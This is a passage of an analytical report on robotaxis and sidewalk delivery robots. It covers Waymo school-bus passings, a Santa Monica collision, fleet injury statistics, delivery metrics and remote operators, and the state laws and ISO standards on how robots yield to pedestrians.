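At about 7:55 that morning, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, an undivided road with a 35-mile-per-hour limit. The bus's red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

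The Waymo's software sent a remote operator in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the operator answered, a fourth human driver passed the bus. The operator replied "No," and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. The driver behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

The car did better than the human drivers around it until an operator gave it a false answer. Its software had correctly stopped the car and sent the operator a question. This failure differs from the one in the recall filing because the car moved in response to the operator's "No." NTSB has not determined the probable cause, and its account doesn't explain the operator's answer. The video may have been poor, the operator may have looked at the wrong vehicle, or the operator may have been rushing to the next question. The car had no passenger who could have complained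 about the wait. Only rushing would be time pressure, and the public record doesn't support that explanation over the other two.

An operator's wrong "No" is much more dangerous than a wrong "Yes," because the car then drives through a place where children may be crossing. After a wrong "Yes," an empty car stands still until somebody corrects the error. Waymo could therefore require a second operator to confirm a "No," or have the car stay put for as long as its cameras detect flashing lights. Either would add a short delay at each stop.

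NHTSA had raised this subject nearly six weeks before the incident in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo dated December 3. The agency told Waymo to describe the criteria its software or a remote operator uses to decide that a car may proceed despite a stopped school bus. It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped bus.

Settling whether Waymo's cars do better than human drivers around school buses requires that second number. Waymo says its updated cars do better, while Koopman roughly estimated that they were perhaps ten times worse. Suppose the fleet met 5,000 stopped buses and illegally passed 20, or 0.4%. If human drivers illegally pass 1% of the stopped buses they meet, the fleet does better than they do, but if they pass 0.04%, it does ten times worse. The January incident shows that people break this law too, but it can't provide a rate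 because the count leaves out drivers who would have stopped but didn't reach the bus.

### Two more federal actions in November 2026

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether an earlier recall fixed the problem, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified took place after November 17, 2025, by which time every affected car had the new software.

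If the fix worked as Waymo described, most of the passings need another explanation. The operator's wrong answer could account for one, and a second software fault could account for others. Alternatively, the first fix may have been incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

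Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. That is fairly encouraging, but the period includes the summer vacation, and passing a bus leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer records it.

Two weeks later, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars respond to police officers directing traffic by hand. The recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions before something temporarily blocked the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The company had finished updating the software on November 6. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet, and that the cars had failed to stay stopped when officers signaled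 them to.

### Stopping and staying stopped

In all these cases, the machine yielded at first and then resumed too early.

| What the car stopped for | Why it moved again | Where the explanation comes from |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, September to November 2025 | The software concluded that the car was in the way | Waymo's filing with NHTSA |
| A school bus, January 12, 2026 | A remote operator said the signals were not active | A preliminary account by NTSB |
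| A police officer's hand signal, 2026 | Probably because something hid the officer | Waymo, as reported by Claims Journal |

Staying stopped is harder than stopping because the software has to keep reaching the right conclusion. Suppose it checks ten times a second whether the bus is still loading, and each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly finding that it isn't. The software makes 300 checks during a 30-second stop, so the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or 26%. If the car drives off after a single wrong result, it will pass about a quarter of the buses it stops for. The chance rises to 83% for a three-minute stop.

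Passengers who board slowly therefore face a greater risk of this kind. A child in a wheelchair who boards by a lift keeps the bus waiting much longer than a child who climbs the steps. According to the NTSB, another Waymo in Austin passed a bus running a special-needs route two days after the January incident, though nothing in the agency's account suggests that the length of the stop was to blame.

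Requiring several checks in a row to show a clear path before the car moves would nearly remove the risk if the errors were independent, but they often aren't. If a truck hides a police officer, every check will miss the officer until the truck moves. A safer rule is for the car to remember why it stopped and to move only when it sees positive evidence that the reason is gone, such as a retracted stop arm or a wave from the officer. The car would sometimes wait for an officer who had already left. It would then need to ask a remote operator, who can make the same mistake as the operator in Michigan.

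### Did pressure to keep moving cause the failures?

The school bus passings may be connected to Waymo's push for assertive driving. By June 2025, observers had seen the cars start before pedestrians finished crossing, and by late September the cars were starting before school buses had finished loading. The car in Austin that drove off with a student still in the road behaved much like the cars Riggs and Schreiber had seen at crosswalks.

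No investigator has established such a link. So far, NHTSA and the NTSB have established only what several cars did. In its own filing, Waymo attributes the early passings to a change in how the software made predictions, combined with an older feature for avoiding obstruction. That feature penalizes standing still, so it is time pressure in the broad sense, but it was meant to save time for the bus. The filing doesn't mention trip times, riders or assertive driving.

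Koopman also warned against guessing the root cause before the NTSB finishes, and expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The government should already have some of the necessary evidence, since NHTSA ordered Waymo to list every relevant change to its software since March 2020 and the reason for each. If the September release also contained changes meant to reduce hesitation, engineers could replay the bus encounters with and without them. For the January incident, investigators would need the video the operator saw, the time the operator took to answer, and any target for answering quickly.

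Investigators did obtain the settings in an older case, the crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car hit her. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It detected an imminent crash with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had programmed the car to then delay emergency braking for one second, so that false alarms wouldn't make it brake hard. At about 43 miles per hour, the car covered 19 meters in that second. Uber relied on a safety driver to step in, but she was looking at her phone.

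Uber deliberately delayed braking, accepting a slower response in exchange for fewer false alarms. It said the delay was meant to prevent violent maneuvers, not to make the car arrive sooner. The perception fault came before the delay and had already used up more than four seconds.

### The collision in Santa Monica

At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had not stopped for her earlier. It had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and was driving away empty.

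NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) uses video to describe the collision. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles waiting in the oncoming lane, went around its front and crossed quickly through the gap behind a large SUV. The Waymo was traveling at 17 miles per hour and braked, but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

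The speed limit there was 25 miles per hour, but a 15-mile-per-hour zone had ended about 40 feet earlier. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) examines whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the time of day and the children nearby. A crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also nearby.

Waymo said the car had slowed to less than 6 miles per hour before it touched the girl. The company used a model to estimate that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 miles per hour. At 14 miles per hour, a car has more than five times as much kinetic energy as at 6. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't give an impact speed, so it can't be used to check Waymo's figure for the car's speed.

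The claim about human drivers is plausible. If both the car and the human brake at 8 meters per second squared from 17 miles per hour, slowing to 6 miles per hour before impact takes about two meters more than slowing to 14 miles per hour. A human who reacted a quarter of a second later than the car would have about two meters less in which to brake.

But the model assumes that the human driver was also going 17 miles per hour at the start, and NHTSA is asking whether that speed was right. Under the same assumptions, a car going 10 miles per hour would have stopped before reaching the girl, because it would have needed only 1.3 meters to brake, compared with the 3.2 meters the Waymo used to slow from 17 to 6. Driving 100 meters at 10 miles per hour instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer. Many human drivers would not have slowed to 10 either, but some would have, and a company can make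 its whole fleet do so.

There is no evidence that the car was under time pressure. It had no rider and was driving well below the speed limit. Investigators should check whether it had a setting that lets cars speed up as soon as a school zone ends, because such a setting would save time on every trip.

### How often robotaxis injure pedestrians

The cases described so far are failures, and Waymo's cars drive millions of miles between them. Waymo publishes the most complete figures comparing its cars with human drivers. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Austin, Atlanta, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

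| Crashes that injured someone | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crashes | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Cyclist crashes | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| Motorcycle crashes | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The Waymo counts come from the crash reports Waymo must send to NHTSA, and include every crash with a reported injury, no matter who was at fault. For the human figures, the researchers divided police-reported crashes by the miles people drove in the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the neighborhoods where Waymo drives most, since dense areas tend to have more crashes. They also raised the human figures because police never hear about an estimated 32% of injury crashes.

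The pedestrian result doesn't depend much on that last correction. Without it, the expected number of crashes falls from 93 to about 63, and the actual seven are still 89% fewer. Chance matters somewhat more because seven is a small number. Allowing for chance alone, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 84% and 97%. The evidence is still strong that Waymo's cars injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than the average human driver in these cities.

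The average human driver is a low standard in some ways, because the average includes people who are drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo would like to compare its cars with sober drivers, but nobody knows how many miles sober people drive. The comparison also can't adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's cars have not yet driven enough miles for a reliable comparison of deaths.

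The figures also combine miles driven with many software versions. The school bus fault appeared with one release, so years of good results with older versions could not have predicted it. Koopman makes the same point about any failure that a new release introduces.

The pooled figure is almost useless as a warning of rare failures. If one of the passings in Austin had injured a child, Waymo's count would have risen from seven to eight, and the reduction would have fallen from 93% to 91%. The actual passings don't affect the figure because nobody was hit. Neither does a car that leaves a pedestrian standing on a median, as at Fowler's crosswalk, so a fleet can cut injuries by 93% and still yield badly.

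Waymo's strong overall record bears on what it should have done in Austin. A reader of Koopman's post asked whether rare failures might be worth accepting if the cars save many lives overall. Had Waymo paused its service at school times, some riders would have switched to human drivers, who injure more pedestrians per mile and also pass school buses. But Waymo had options short of a full pause. As Koopman suggests, it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them. Riders would have lost a little time to detours while engineers worked on a fix.

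## Company records and what delivery metrics reward

A detour that delays a robotaxi rider by a few minutes could, if the robot were carrying hot food instead, require its company to refund the whole meal. Asplund interviewed the two executives in *Zach Rash & Daniel Singer, CEO & CBO of Coco Robotics*, when Coco had about 1,000 robots. Rash said there are 15 or 20 minutes to deliver a complete order of prepared food on time.

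Singer used made-up numbers to explain why this matters. Suppose the company earns $1 on each of 100 orders, and an average order costs the customer $50. Refunding two orders that arrive late, cold or not at all would use up the $100, while refunding one would leave $50. Rash wants to approach one failure in 1,000 orders, at which point refunds would take 5% of the profit. He guessed that human drivers fail on 2% to 5% of orders, but said he didn't have exact numbers.

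Refunds make waiting much more expensive on some trips than on others. Suppose customers get their money back if a meal takes longer than 20 minutes. A robot with six minutes to spare can wait 12 seconds for the person with the walking frame at almost no cost. If the robot is so close to the deadline that the same wait raises the chance of a refund by one percentage point, the wait costs 50 cents on average, or half the profit on the order. Someone watching a random sample of trips might see very few that close to the deadline.

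Singer's example doesn't show how many refunds a faster robot would prevent, because it combines late meals with missing ones. Robots also lose time after they arrive. Coco's customers take about three minutes on average to collect their food, and Rash said the slowest tenth might take 10 or 15. Rash wants the robots making trips all day, and these waits keep a robot from its next order, even though they don't make the current meal late.

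### What Serve Robotics reports

Serve Robotics has to publish more than Coco because its shares trade on a stock exchange. Serve's *Form 10-Q* (2026), which covers the first quarter of the year, lists two key metrics. Daily active robots are the average number of robots that make deliveries each day. Daily supply hours are the total hours per day that those robots are available for deliveries. The table also uses the company's results for the third quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026.

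| Quarter | Daily active robots | Daily supply hours | Hours per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 312 | 3,781 | 12.1 |
| January to March 2026 | 812 | 10,295 | 12.7 |
| April to June 2026 | 792 | 9,809 | 12.4 |

The 2026 figures include hospital robots. Neither metric depends on how fast a robot moves or how it treats people. A robot counts as active and available whether it waits a minute for a wheelchair user or makes the wheelchair user back up.

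Serve also publishes its completion rate, which was 99.8% in its 2025 results (Serve Robotics, 2026) and 99.9% in November 2026. By these figures, failures fell from two in 1,000 deliveries to one. But a completed delivery may still have been late, or the robot may have made ten people step aside on the way. If the robot had waited for those people until the customer canceled, the delivery would probably have counted as a failure.

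On Serve Robotics' August earnings call, chief financial officer Brian Read said that one priority was to "grow revenue per robot and per hour" (Serve Robotics, 2026). The results released that day don't include revenue per hour, but they allow a rough estimate. The fleet brought in $2.3 million from April to June and was available for about 893,000 hours, so it earned about $2.58 per hour, including revenue from advertising, data sales and hospital work. Serve's cost of revenue, which also covers its software business, was about $13.46 per hour.

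A company with such losses has a strong reason to seek more deliveries from each robot, but driving faster may not produce them if the robots don't have enough orders. Serve's deliveries for Uber fell that spring after 17 quarters of growth. Serve blamed low use of its robots and changes in how the two companies worked together, and said customer demand had held steady. Serve doesn't intend to renew the agreement in 2027, according to Axios' *Serve Robotics plots new strategy after breakup with Uber Eats* (2026). Sanders reports that revenue fell from $3.24 million to $2.83 million the following quarter, although Serve said its robots had become 13% faster.

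Serve's key metrics and the highlights of its results don't include collisions, near misses, complaints, pedestrian delay or how often robots blocked someone's way. Its quarterly report warns investors that injuries and failures to comply with disability law could harm the business. Serve may well count such events internally, but these results don't show how often they happen.

### Estimating the cost of courtesy

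In the PopNavShift simulation, a robot took 5.5 seconds longer per encounter with early yielding than with late avoidance. If a delivery robot lost 5.5 seconds in each of 20 encounters on a trip, it would lose 110 seconds, about 9% of a 20-minute window or 12% of a 15-minute one. With five encounters, it would lose about 28 seconds, or about 2% of the 20-minute window.

The figure of twenty encounters is an assumption. The 5.5 seconds may also be too high because it includes failed runs, and most people on a wide sidewalk don't need the robot to pull over.

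A Serve robot brings in roughly $2.58 per hour, so 110 seconds of its time is worth about 8 cents. In Singer's example, a refund costs $50. The cost of yielding therefore depends mostly on whether the delay makes a meal late enough for a refund, and much less on the revenue the robot could have earned in that time.

Companies can also save time in ways that don't involve pedestrians. If customers collected their food in one minute instead of three, the robot would save more time than it lost by yielding 20 times. Rash used a five-minute delay, as long as 55 early yields, to show how damaging a stall can be.

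But early yielding may also cause stalls. The simulated robots ran out of time in 13% of runs with early yielding and 7% with late avoidance. If each extra timeout led to a five-minute wait for help, the extra stalls alone would add an average of 18 seconds per encounter, or six minutes over 20 encounters. Ordinary sidewalks are probably easier to navigate than the simulated bottlenecks. Still, a company that saw even a fraction of this effect would have a stronger reason to drop early yielding than the few seconds lost in a normal encounter.

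### Remote operators

A stalled robot often stays stopped until a remote operator responds. TaskUs' *Saving Dinner from the Last-Mile Robot Delivery Chaos* describes how the outsourcing company took over remote operation for an unnamed robot company in six US markets. The client's earlier contractor had trouble with absent staff, so robots sat at intersections until someone was free. TaskUs rewrote the training and, after finding that video gamers were a poorer fit than expected, began hiring people with driving experience.

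TaskUs says the client then cut more than four minutes off late deliveries, and it claims a zero accident rate. It also says the robots' travel speed rose by 6% month over month. That figure probably describes a short period, because speed would double in a year at that rate.

These figures come from an advertisement, and TaskUs does not give the number of trips or define an accident. Zero accidents in 1,000 trips would be consistent with a true rate as high as about one in 330. With zero accidents in 100,000 trips, the highest consistent rate would be about one in 33,000. Blocking a wheelchair user without touching them would probably not count as an accident.

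The results still suggest that a fleet can save time by keeping supervisors available. Supervisors were on duty 95% of the time, against a target of 87.5%, so robots presumably waited less for help, which would also have benefited anyone stuck behind a stalled robot. TaskUs doesn't say how much of the extra speed came from shorter waits and how much from faster driving, which could leave pedestrians less room or time.

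*Navigating the Last Mile* (2025) gives a less promotional account of the work, based on interviews with 15 industry professionals in five countries. One said that an operator usually handles three robots, or about seven at Starship. Another company used one operator per robot until recently. A third interviewee hoped that one person could eventually handle 10 to 100 tasks at once by giving robots instructions instead of driving them.

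Operators who switch between robots have to understand a new street each time. One interviewee said nothing carries over from the previous session, and another said that taking control of a robot doesn't mean understanding its situation. Operators work from screens, without the sounds and physical sensations of driving, and poor connections can delay the video. According to one interviewee, a good driver can work 12 hours with a well-designed interface but is mentally exhausted after 4 hours with a bad one.

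An operator who has just taken over may not know that the person in front of the robot has already backed up once to make room. This can happen without time pressure, but a queue of other robots makes it more likely because it gives the operator a reason not to spend time finding out.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue can grow. Suppose each robot averages 30 minutes of running before it needs help, and an operator averages two minutes to help it. Both times vary randomly, and the operator takes requests in the order they arrive.

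| Robots per operator | Average time to help | Average wait before help starts |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 7 | 2 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10 | 2 minutes | 1 minute 55 seconds |
| 10 | 1 minute | 23 seconds |

Going from three robots to ten makes the average wait for an operator about seven times as long. With ten robots, halving the time spent on each request cuts that wait by four fifths. A manager would therefore be tempted to ask for quicker answers, even though an operator may need the extra minute to back a robot out of a narrow gap or check whether a school bus is still loading.

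No public record shows that a sidewalk robot company sets a target for answering time. *Navigating the Last Mile* reports difficulty getting details of operators' scripts, partly because companies treat them as confidential. It also warns that its sample may not represent control room workers.

The interviews contain one example of operators rushing. Some got frustrated with remote troubleshooting and called for a field technician too soon, which saves the operator effort but can leave the robot standing on the sidewalk for much longer. This didn't involve pushing past anyone. Operators also sometimes speak to people who greet a robot, or ask people in its way to move. The researchers expect friendly conversations to become rarer as fleets grow, because these conversations delay deliveries.

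In *Robot Pilot*, a job advertisement that has since closed, Coco asked for people who could make decisions under pressure and work 40 hours a week, including nights and weekends. It also told them to drive "carefully and responsibly." The advertisement mentions no speed or delivery target, so it is evidence that the job was demanding, but not that Coco told pilots to hurry past pedestrians.

### How a metric could change a robot's behavior

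A delivery metric can affect pedestrians only if someone responds to it by changing a setting, a route, an instruction or the software. Companies have disclosed some changes of this kind but have rarely said why they made them.

| What could change | Possible effect on pedestrians | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Planner weights | The robot accepts less room or goes first more often | No sidewalk robot company has disclosed its weights; Waymo has said it made its cars more assertive |
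| Speed limits | People have less time to react | Serve reported faster robots but not whether it had raised a limit |
| Route choice | The robot meets more or fewer people | Coco uses pedestrian density to find the fastest route |
| Operator targets | The operator spends less time on each encounter | TaskUs had a target for time on duty; no known target for answering time |
| Software releases | The company keeps whichever version delivers faster | Coco has described a speed standard for its autonomous software |

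Route choice has the clearest documentation. Rash told Asplund that Coco keeps a live map of how many pedestrians use each stretch of sidewalk by time and day of the week. The map also shows parked cars, broken traffic lights, snow, floods and construction, and Coco uses it to choose the fastest routes for its robots.

Software releases could make robots less courteous without anyone intending it. By Rash's standard, autonomous driving software should be at least as fast as a remote operator on 99.9% of trips. Suppose an operator completes a route in 15 minutes by squeezing past everyone. Software that drives equally well but spends 110 seconds yielding takes nearly 17 minutes and fails the comparison. An engineer could fix this by making the robot yield less, without ever seeing a pedestrian who had to step aside.

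A company could avoid this by subtracting the time spent yielding before it compares two versions. It could also measure pedestrian delay and reject any version that increases it. Rash mentions neither adjustment when he describes the standard, but he was explaining the business, not the full test procedure.

Serve told investors in August that new AI models were making its robots "safer, faster, smarter." All of this may be true, since a robot that recognizes a person's direction earlier can slow down less and still leave more room. An outsider would need data on speed and pedestrian delay from the same trips to tell whether the robots had improved in this way or were just yielding less.

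### Evidence from people with deadlines

Human couriers are the closest comparison because they carry the same meals under similar time limits. In December 1993, a St. Louis jury awarded more than $78 million to a woman injured by a Domino's Pizza driver who had run a red light. Domino's dropped its 30-minute delivery guarantee within days. The case shows that a company will give up a delivery promise when the legal cost is high enough, but it doesn't prove that the promise caused the crash, since drivers without a deadline also run red lights.

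Surveys of couriers have a similar limitation. If couriers with tighter deadlines report more crashes, the deadlines may be the cause, but those couriers may also travel farther or work at busier times. Pay also complicates the comparison, because a courier who is paid per order has a reason to hurry even when no single meal is late.

Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers decide who is in a hurry. The Leeds crossing study, for example, is good causal evidence that hurry makes people accept smaller gaps in traffic. But its participants were pedestrians, not couriers paid per delivery.

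The result probably applies better to remote operators than to software. An operator can feel rushed and may accept a smaller gap without noticing, while a planner accepts one only if its settings or training allow it. Unlike a bicycle courier, though, an operator watching a screen in another city can't get hurt by misjudging a gap, and so has one less reason to be careful.

A robot company could test the effect directly by randomly giving some orders a 15-minute promise and others a 20-minute one, then recording the share of encounters in which pedestrians have to adjust. If the true shares were 55% and 50%, the company would need about 1,600 encounters in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A fleet of several hundred robots could probably record that many in a day. The test would have to keep the robots' usual safety limits in place, and it would work only if the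 planner or the operator received the promised time.

### Reasons for a company to be patient

The incentives don't all favor speed, because a city that bans a fleet stops all of that fleet's deliveries there. Serve Robotics' quarterly report says the company's growth depends on permission from local governments, which could limit the number, size or autonomy of its robots. The company told investors on an earnings call that it earns the right to expand by operating safely, transparently and with respect for the community (Serve Robotics, 2025).

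Publicity is another reason. Advertising made up nearly half of Serve Robotics' food delivery revenue in the second quarter of 2026. A brand that pays to appear on a robot is unlikely to want its logo in a widely shared video like Mark Chaney's.

Suppose hurrying prevents one $50 refund in every 1,000 deliveries, which saves 5 cents per delivery. If a serious injury costs the company $500,000, hurrying stops being worthwhile once it adds one such injury per 10 million deliveries. A very small increase in danger would therefore be enough to make a company that counted both costs decide against hurrying.

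The company can't detect such a small increase in injuries. A company that makes 100,000 deliveries a month would notice 100 fewer refunds almost immediately, but would need more than eight years to make 10 million deliveries. Even then, it might by chance have had either no additional injuries or two. Managers who judge a change by last month's results will see the savings but not the risk, even if they care about both. Near misses and hard stops are more frequent than injuries, so counting them would give an earlier warning.

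The argument from crashes also hardly applies to a person whom the robot only delays. If someone with a walking frame waits outside the construction fence for a few seconds, the company has no injury to pay for and probably receives no complaint. Permits can protect that person only if the city learns about such delays and acts on them.

Routing around crowds may speed up deliveries and also help pedestrians. At 1.5 meters per second, a robot covers 165 meters in the 110 seconds from the earlier illustration. If a quieter street adds only 100 meters and avoids all 20 encounters, the meal arrives about 43 seconds sooner and 20 people don't have to deal with a robot. A robot that pushes through crowds loses less time there, so its routing software is less likely to choose the quieter street. Programming a robot to yield could therefore also lead it to take routes where it needs to yield less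 often.

A quiet street can still have a narrow sidewalk, and one encounter there may be worse for a wheelchair user than several on a wide sidewalk. The features Rash listed for Coco's map don't include sidewalk width or usable curb ramps. If Coco added those, the software could avoid stretches where a robot and a wheelchair can't pass each other, or send the robot in only when its cameras show the stretch is empty.

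## Laws, standards and audits

A company can choose how readily its robots wait for people, unless a law or permit specifies this. Many US states give sidewalk robots the rights and duties of pedestrians but require them to yield to human pedestrians. The wording varies by state, and some of the differences affect people on the sidewalk.

The Florida House of Representatives' *Personal delivery devices* (2017) sets two conditions on a robot's pedestrian rights. The robot must yield the right of way to pedestrians on the sidewalk or crosswalk, and it must not "unreasonably interfere" with pedestrians or traffic. The New Hampshire General Court's *Personal Delivery Devices and Mobile Carriers*, in force since June 2022, has almost the same wording.

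The Texas Legislature's *Personal Delivery and Mobile Carrying Devices* (2019) requires a robot to yield to "all other traffic, including pedestrians." The rule also protects cyclists, such as the man who says an Avride robot injured him in Austin. Taken literally, it would require two robots that meet on a sidewalk to yield to each other. Texas's definition of pedestrians includes people in manual wheelchairs and in battery-powered ones that can't exceed 8 miles per hour.

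According to the text in the legal database Counsel Stack, Utah's statute requires robots to yield to pedestrians and separately bans unreasonable interference.

| State | Whom a robot must yield to | Speed limit on sidewalks | Human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida (2017 text) | Pedestrians on the sidewalk or crosswalk | Not in this section | An operator must actively control or monitor the robot |
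| New Hampshire | Pedestrians on the sidewalk or crosswalk | 10 mph | An operator must control or monitor the robot |
| Texas | All other traffic | 10 mph, or as low as 7 mph if a city decides | A person must be able to monitor or control the robot |
| Utah | Pedestrians | 10 mph | Not required |

Under an unusual Utah rule, a company is responsible if its robot ignores a signal, unreasonably interferes with people or carries hazardous material, even if a technical malfunction is the cause. The duty to yield is in a different subsection, which the malfunction rule doesn't refer to. If a software fault makes a robot go ahead of a person, a lawyer might therefore have to show that the robot also interfered unreasonably to hold the company responsible. Any violation is an infraction, a minor offense.

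### What the word "yield" leaves open

None of the four statutes defines yielding. The term comes from road traffic, where a driver who yields usually waits outside the intersection, so stopping is enough to let others through. On a sidewalk, the robot and the pedestrian share the same space, so a stopped robot may still be in the way.

A company could argue, much as Coco's cofounder did, that a robot stopped in the middle of the path has yielded because it didn't go first. A wheelchair user who had to back up could reply that having the right of way is useless when a robot is blocking the path.

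The rule against unreasonable interference fits a stopped robot better, but its effect depends on what counts as unreasonable. The robot on the curb ramp in Pittsburgh may have delayed Emily Ackerman by only a few seconds, but she spent them in a four-lane street as the light changed. Under wording like Florida's, a court would have to decide whether the short delay or the danger mattered more.

The statutes also don't specify how early a robot must start to yield. A robot that responds in half a second and brakes at 2 meters per second squared needs 1.7 meters to stop from 4 miles per hour, and 7.2 meters from 10 miles per hour. If it brakes at the last possible moment, it may comply with the law, but by then a person with a walking frame will probably have stopped. In the Toyota corridor experiment, people were most comfortable when the robot began to move aside eight meters away. A legislature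 could set a distance like that by statute, though the distance would have to vary with the robot's speed and the width of the sidewalk.

None of the four statutes lets a robot go first because its delivery is late or urgent, even if it is carrying medicine. The duty to yield therefore works like a high-ranking rule in an ordered list. The word "unreasonably" works more like a factor weighed against others, because a company can argue that a short delay was acceptable. The company might cite the customer's wait, but that would be a weak excuse for making a pedestrian wait.

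### Limits on speed and weight

Pennsylvania allows larger and faster robots than most states. According to Pittsburgh City Paper's *Pennsylvania legalizes autonomous delivery robots, classifies them as pedestrians*, the robots may weigh up to 550 pounds without cargo and travel at up to 12 miles per hour on sidewalks and 25 on roads. Washington State's weight limit is 120 pounds. Pennsylvania treats the robots as pedestrians on condition that they yield to people on foot and on bicycles.

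A 550-pound robot at 12 miles per hour has about 60 times the kinetic energy of an 80-pound Starship robot at 4 miles per hour. Eric Boerer of the advocacy group Bike Pittsburgh pointed out that people walk at 3 or 4 miles per hour and that the city has narrow sidewalks.

Companies now run their robots well below these limits. In CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program*, Coco and Serve both say their robots in Chicago can't exceed 5 miles per hour and slow down near pedestrians. But a company in Texas could double that speed without asking the state for permission. Going faster is one of the simplest ways to make up time. Covering 500 meters at 10 miles per hour instead of 4 saves almost three minutes, more than the estimated time lost by yielding early to 20 people.

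A Texas city can lower the 10-mile-per-hour speed limit only if it finds that speed unreasonable or unsafe for an area, and then only to 7. The highest speed in the Swiss crash tests was about the same, and at that speed the child dummy's head-injury score exceeded the threshold car-safety testers use.

All four statutes in the table also require at least $100,000 of liability insurance. In Florida and New Hampshire, the minimum covers damage from a company's "combined operations," so a firm with 500 robots needs no more insurance than a firm with five. One serious injury could cost more than the required minimum. Companies may well buy more coverage, but the minimum gives them little reason to slow their robots down.

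### Other countries

Toronto took the simplest approach in 2021 by banning delivery robots from all sidewalks and bike lanes, according to CBS News. The ban avoids the question of how robots should yield there, but food may instead be delivered by car or bicycle, by couriers who also have deadlines.

The Polish technology site Geekweek Interia reported in July 2026 that the British government planned to legalize delivery robots on pavements, and that the plan had caused a sharp dispute over safety (*Z drogi śledzie, robot jedzie. Na chodnikach może się zrobić tłoczno*, 2026). If the British rules also require robots to "give way," they will need to specify whether stopping is enough.

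### The unfinished international standard

A technical standard could supply the distances and procedures missing from the statutes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is developing a series, ISO 4448, on robots in public places. ISO published the first part, *Intelligent transport systems*, in August 2024. It gives an overview of the subject and of the parts to come. Companies don't have to follow ISO standards unless a law, permit or contract requires it.

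The overview defines a bystander as anyone near a robot who is uninvolved, inattentive, unprotected or untrained. This includes children and people reading their phones, whom many experiments leave out.

It also introduces the "shy distance," the minimum distance that an authority tells robots to try to keep from bystanders. Other rules can use multiples of it. For example, two robots might pass each other at half the shy distance, and a robot following a person might have to stay back three times the shy distance.

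If a city set the shy distance at 60 centimeters, a robot 57 centimeters wide and a walking frame 60 centimeters wide would need 1.77 meters to pass each other. A five-foot sidewalk is only 1.52 meters wide, so the robot would have to wait somewhere wider, which is what someone with a walking frame needs it to do. But the definition of shy distance requires only that a robot "attempt to maintain" it, so a company could let its robot squeeze past and say that it had tried.

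Part 7, on how robots behave on human pathways, should settle such cases. ISO received a proposal for it on May 2, 2024, the first step in a long process, and no later step appears to be public. It received a proposal for Part 5, on robots' access to those pathways, on the same day.

Part 3, which covers how a robot anticipates risks at middle distance during a trip, is further along. ISO describes it as an approved project with a draft prepared by a working group, a stage it reached in May 2026. This part could help with narrow stretches, because a robot that detects the construction fence from 30 meters away can wait before the gap instead of stopping inside it.

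In April 2024, ISO abandoned a proposal on how robots should communicate with people on footways. The committee may only have been reorganizing the series, since the overview published four months later still lists signals from robots to humans as a planned topic.

A separate ISO project, the draft standard *Robotics* (ISO 18646-7), is closer to a test of yielding. It measures how well a robot can travel around people without affecting their behavior. Real people walk through a set of test areas, and the testers record the robot's travel time and the change in people's walking speed. The testers don't need to know anything about the robot's software. A committee vote on the draft closed in April 2025.

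Measuring both a robot's travel time and how much it slows people shows much of the trade-off between its time and theirs. Suppose one robot finishes in 20 seconds without slowing anyone, while another takes 15 seconds but slows people by 10%. Over ten meters, someone who normally walks at 1.2 meters per second loses 0.9 seconds to the second robot. A buyer who saw only the travel times would choose the faster robot.

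Measuring only walking speed would miss a person who steps off the curb without slowing down. The result also depends on who is walking. The draft's published description includes no comparison of robots with and without a deadline.

### What regulators receive

NHTSA receives crash reports and recall filings from robotaxi companies, but it does not routinely receive counts of failures to yield. It can demand settings, software histories and counts of encounters, as it did in the investigation that led to the school bus recall query.

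NHTSA doesn't consider sidewalk robots motor vehicles, so there aren't even federal crash reports for them. The four statutes in the table don't fill that gap. They require a robot to carry an identification number and its operator's name and contact details, so that people can find out whom to call with a complaint. But a blind pedestrian can't read the marker, and anyone else has to read it before the robot leaves.

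Pennsylvania requires companies to report an incident to the state transportation department within 24 hours, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The department can suspend a company that doesn't report, and it can revoke a company's authorization if the robots can't operate safely. Avride reported its robot's collision with Li Gordon-Washington under the reporting rule.

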